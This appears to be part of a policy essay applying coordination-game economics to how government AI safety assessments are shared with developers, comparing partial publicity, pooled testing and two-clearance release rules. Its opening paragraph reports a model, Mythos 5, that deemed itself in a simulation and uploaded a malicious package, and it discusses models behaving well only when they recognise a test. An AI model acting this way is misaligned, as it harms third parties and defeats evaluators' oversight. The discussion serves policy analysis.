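Changing contractors also can't remove errors that come from the AI model being tested, such as good behaviour that depends on recognising a test. The incidents at Anthropic show that models reason about whether their surroundings are real and can get it wrong. Mythos 5 noted that uploading a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, and went ahead with the upload.

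Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, and the damage was visible. A model that correctly recognised a test and behaved well only for that reason would leave no such evidence. Developers of such models could all make the same mistake, even without seeing a common assessment.

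## How can an assessment be shared so that developers still use their own evidence?

The most promising ways are to pool developers' test results with the government's, and to allow a model's release only when both the government and the developer have cleared it. Economists have also studied sharing information with only some people and keeping it deliberately vague, but these methods suit interest rates better than safety warnings.

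### Staying silent, or telling only some developers

A government could publish an assessment only when it is precise enough to do more good than harm. In Morris and Shin's model that is a low hurdle, but it rises if shared errors are especially costly. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, write λ for the cost of a shared error relative to an equal amount of scatter among the actors. Silence is then better when

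α/β < λ − 2(1 − r)

When λ = 1, this is Morris and Shin's condition. In the five-developer example, where α/β is 2 and r is 3/4, publishing does more harm than good when λ is above 2.5. A government can't measure any of these quantities well. It would also have to decide whether to publish before seeing the result, because otherwise developers would draw conclusions from its silence.

In 2008, Cornand and Heinemann proposed a less drastic method called partial publicity, in which the authority shares its signal with only a share P of the actors. The rest can't react to it, and the informed actors react less because they know that some others haven't heard it. In equilibrium, the informed actors give the signal a weight of α/(α + (1 − rP)β). The table shows the average squared miss for r = 3/4 and β = 1. If nobody hears the signal, the average squared miss is 1.

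| Precision of public signal (α) | Best share to tell | Miss if everyone hears | Miss if the best share hears | Miss with ideal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 | 50% | 1.33 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In this model, telling the right share of people is better than telling nobody, however noisy the public signal. But the gain over telling everyone is large only when the signal is poor. When the public signal is twice as precise as each private one, as in the five-developer example, telling everyone is best.

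Another method is to make the assessment deliberately vague. Everyone receives it, but each person reads it slightly differently, which adds a private error to the public one. Baeriswyl and Cornand prove that this is equivalent in theory to telling only part of the group. At α = 1/2, for example, a private error with a variance of 1.5 has the same effect on the average weight and the average miss as telling two-thirds of the group.

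The experiment tested both methods on 126 people, mainly students in Strasbourg, who played the beauty contest in groups of seven with r = 0.85. Private hints were within 10 of the truth. The shared hint was within 10 in some sessions and within 15 in others. In one version only five of the seven players saw the shared hint, and in another each player saw it with a separate error added. The last row for each kind of hint shows the miss that would result if every player who saw the hint used the average weight in every round.

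| | Everyone sees the hint | Five of seven see it | Everyone sees it blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hint within 10: average weight in equilibrium | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hint within 10: observed average weight | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Hint within 10: average squared miss | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Hint within 15: average weight in equilibrium | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Hint within 15: observed average weight | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
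| Hint within 15: average squared miss | 44 | 38 | 35 |

Both methods reduced reliance on the shared hint, as intended. But when the hint was as good as the private ones, they would have made the players' choices less accurate. The players had overweighted the clear hint by less than the theory predicts, so losing information would have reduced accuracy more than correcting the overweighting improved it. With the poorer hint, both methods helped, but a group with no shared hint would have done better still, with a miss of 33.

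Players who saw the hint when two others didn't gave it a weight of 0.67, almost the same as when everyone saw it. They seem to have ignored that others were uninformed, so partial publicity worked only because two players didn't see the hint. Blurring the hint did change how people behaved, though many simply chose the midpoint between their two hints.

Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer vagueness for central banks, because the press would soon spread anything important and because it's unfair to inform only some people. Being vague and informing only some people are both harder to defend for a safety warning. A trader who misses a forecast makes a slightly worse guess and mostly harms themselves, but a developer who misses a warning may release a dangerous model that harms other people. Suppose five developers have dangerous models. The government's assessment has a 10% chance of missing the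 danger, and so does each developer's own test, independently. If all five follow the government, the chance of at least one release is 10%. If one developer doesn't hear the warning and relies on its own test, the chance rises to 19%. A developer can also read a vague warning in whatever way suits its business.

American agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so the current scheme may already amount to partial publicity. But it seems intended to keep information secret, and there is no reason to expect the agencies to choose the proportion of developers that would make the best use of the information.

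### Publishing the evidence instead of a verdict

A detailed report can have some of the benefits of vagueness without discarding information. *Socially Optimal Coordination* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) compares two kinds of message a policymaker could send: detailed ones, which people will interpret differently, and simple ones, which convey less but mean the same to everyone. Simple messages can be better if the group benefits from more agreement. By the same reasoning, detailed messages are better for developers who already rely too much on what they all know.

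A more detailed assessment also helps when developers have no wish to match one another. In the earlier example, a government verdict was right 80% of the time and each developer's own test 70% of the time, so no developer acted on its own test. Suppose half of the government's verdicts rest on strong evidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half are right only 65% of the time. If the government says which kind each verdict is, a developer should follow the strong ones and trust its own test over the weak ones. It will then be right 82.5% of the time instead of 80%, and its own test will decide half of the cases.

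But people don't always use error margins well. Participants in Baeriswyl and Cornand's other experiment knew the margins and still trusted the poor shared hint far too much. A government might therefore do better to say outright that a weak result shouldn't override a developer's own tests.

Publishing methods carries risks too. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, sorts government testers' information by how safely they can share it with their counterparts abroad. General evaluation standards and testing software are safe to share. Detailed methods need more care, because a technique for drawing out a model's dangerous ability in a test can also help a criminal do the same. Results from before a model's release are more sensitive still, because companies that fear leaks to competitors may stop cooperating unless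 the law compels them.

Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes share so much that they stop checking each other's work. The same could happen to developers, whose errors would become more alike if they replaced their own tests with the government's published ones. One compromise would be to publish the results and their uncertainty in full, but only enough of the method for others to judge its weaknesses.

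The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The White House hasn't disclosed its testing metrics, as Wang reported, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its findings on particular systems. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to make public the scheme's criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

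### Recording a judgement before seeing the government's

Developers could also write down their own estimate of the danger before they learn the government's. Structured forecasting often starts this way. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give anonymous estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It helps to collect independent estimates first because Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that when people answering factual questions saw each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together but the group didn't become more accurate.

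In Morris and Shin's model, recording a score before seeing the government's does not change how a developer acts. Developer E would write down its score of 70, see the government's 46, and still act as if the danger were 48.7. The records help only if someone uses them. In the 80/70 example, a regulator with sealed records from five developers could overturn the government's verdict when at least four of them contradicted it, which no single developer could do. The decision would then be right 88% of the time instead of 80%.

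A deadline for the record would also make it harder for a developer to skip its own test and wait for the government's. The main drawback is legal. If E released its model and something went wrong, a signed estimate of 70 would be damaging evidence in court, so E might report a more favorable number or avoid tests that might produce a bad result. Keeping the records confidential would reduce that temptation, but it would make it harder for outsiders to spot a developer that ignored its own warnings.

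California's SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. By then, a developer may have seen a government assessment. Requiring a dated draft before government testing begins would be a small addition to the law.

### Pooling everyone's tests

Developers could go further and publish their test results for each other to use. In the five-developer example, the best estimate from all six scores has an average squared miss of 8.6, compared with 20 when each developer combines only its own score with the government's. Publishing the results also eliminates overweighting, because developers no longer have private evidence to neglect.

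Pooling gives every developer the same error, but a much smaller one. With a true danger of 60 and a release threshold of 55, the chance that at least one developer releases falls from 31% to 4.4%. If the pooled estimate falls below the threshold, all five release, but this is rare enough that pooling does less damage on average, even if damage grows with the square of the number of releases. The gain is smaller if the developers' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.42, the figure found for leading language models that judged answers, the average squared error is 15.5 and the chance of a release is 10%.

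Developers have reasons to keep results secret, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding lawsuits. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* finds that even when sharing has no direct downside, actors may stay silent because they fear that others will overreact.

In the earlier example, Ann wants to match both Bob and the truth, while Bob and Carol care mostly about matching each other. Suppose the signal that everyone saw now belongs to Ann, who can publish it or use it alone.

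| | Ann keeps the signal | Ann publishes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's payoff | −1.30 | −1.54 |
| Bob's and Carol's payoffs, each | −1.95 | −0.40 |
| Total | −5.20 | −2.34 |

Ann keeps the signal to herself because publishing it would leave her 0.24 worse off, even though it would leave Bob and Carol about 3.1 better off between them. If she published a noisy signal, Bob and Carol would rely on it to match each other, and Bob would move away from the truth. A small AI company might likewise hesitate to publish a preliminary result if it expected two market leaders to base their policies on it.

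In this model Ann decides before she knows what the signal will be. A real developer usually knows whether its result is embarrassing, so it has another reason to publish selectively. A legal duty to report would deal with both problems. Three members of the House of Representatives are drafting a bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would require incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Incident reports would pool evidence about failures, but not necessarily the results of ordinary tests.

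### Making agreement pay less

If developers overweight a verdict because matching rivals pays, a government can change what pays. Angeletos and Pavan show that a tax can do this without restricting information. In their model, actors choose how much to invest, and the government later charges a tax on each unit proportional to

(r − r*)(ā − θ)

where ā is the average investment and θ is the level that the facts justified. The government returns the revenue in equal shares. When r is above r*, an actor who expects the others to overshoot also expects a high tax, and so has less reason to follow them. At the right rate, everyone behaves as if their coordination motive were r*. Developer E would act on its honest estimate of 54 instead of 48.7 if r* were 0, and more precise public information could no longer do harm.

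Laboratory evidence supports the basic idea, since players in Cornand and Heinemann's experiments relied less on the shared hint when matching paid less.

The tax is much harder to apply to AI, because the government must know the truth afterwards. In the theoretical model, the government can work it out from the average action and its own signal, because private errors cancel in a large group. With only five companies, the errors wouldn't cancel, and the true danger of an AI system that has caused no accident may stay unknown.

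Legal liability is a cruder tool, but it needs less information because it applies only when harm occurs. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would give a developer a stronger reason to act on its own evidence of risk, as long as a favourable government assessment doesn't protect it in court.

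Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care for AI companies. Such a duty could punish carelessness while still giving developers a reason to match their rivals, because courts judge care partly by what others in the industry do.

### Requiring two clearances

Under a two-clearance rule, a developer can release a model only if the government's assessment and the developer's own tests both find it safe. The table compares this rule with the simpler rules, assuming that five developers have similar models, that every test misses 10% of unsafe models and flags 10% of safe ones, and that the tests' errors are independent.

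| Rule | At least one dangerous model released | All five released | Damage if it grows with the square | A given safe model released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each developer follows its own test | 41% | 0.001% | 0.70 | 90% |
| All follow the government | 10% | 10% | 2.50 | 90% |
| Both must clear the model | 4.1% | 0.0001% | 0.07 | 81% |

The rule works well whether one release can do all the damage or several releases make each other worse. But each developer holds back a safe model 19% of the time instead of 10%. The public loses less than that. If the public gets the full benefit as soon as any developer releases a safe model, it misses out about 10% of the time, the same as when everyone follows the government.

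The gain depends on the government and the developers making different mistakes. Suppose, as before, that correlated tests succeed or fail together 42% of the time and are independent otherwise.

| Which errors are correlated | At least one dangerous model released | A given safe model released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.1% | 81% |
| The developers' with each other, but not with the government's | 2.8% | 81% |
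| All six | 6.6% | 85% |
| All six, perfectly | 10% | 90% |

If the developers' errors are correlated only with each other, the rule is safer, because there are fewer separate chances for a mistake when the government misses a danger. The rule is weaker when the government shares the developers' errors, for example because they all use the same benchmark. A government that wants to add protection should therefore design its tests to differ from the developers' tests, even if its tests are somewhat less accurate.

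Each developer must also base its clearance on its own evidence. If the government's score is 46, all five developers release their models when they may count that score towards their own clearance, but only Developer A clears its model when each must use its own score alone. Even with this requirement, a developer may test less carefully because it expects the government to catch its mistakes. If the developers' miss rates rose to 30%, the chance of a dangerous release would double to 8.3%.

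Several bills in Congress come close to this rule. Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act with the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

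The SAFE AI Act requires developers to have safety frameworks and adds a check by government evaluators working inside the companies. Those evaluators would have much better access than outsiders, so their assessments should be more precise, particularly about misalignment. But they might come to use the company's tools and share its assumptions, which would make their errors more like the developer's.

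The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent testing organisations. If each developer had a different tester with an independent 10% miss rate, the chance of at least one dangerous release would be 4.9%, slightly higher than with a single government tester, but one tester's mistake could no longer clear all five models. This advantage disappears if the developers hire the same organisation, as four of them did when they used Irregular's hacking tests.

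Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Outside checks may arrive sooner, because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. With so little time, several developers may well choose the same auditor.
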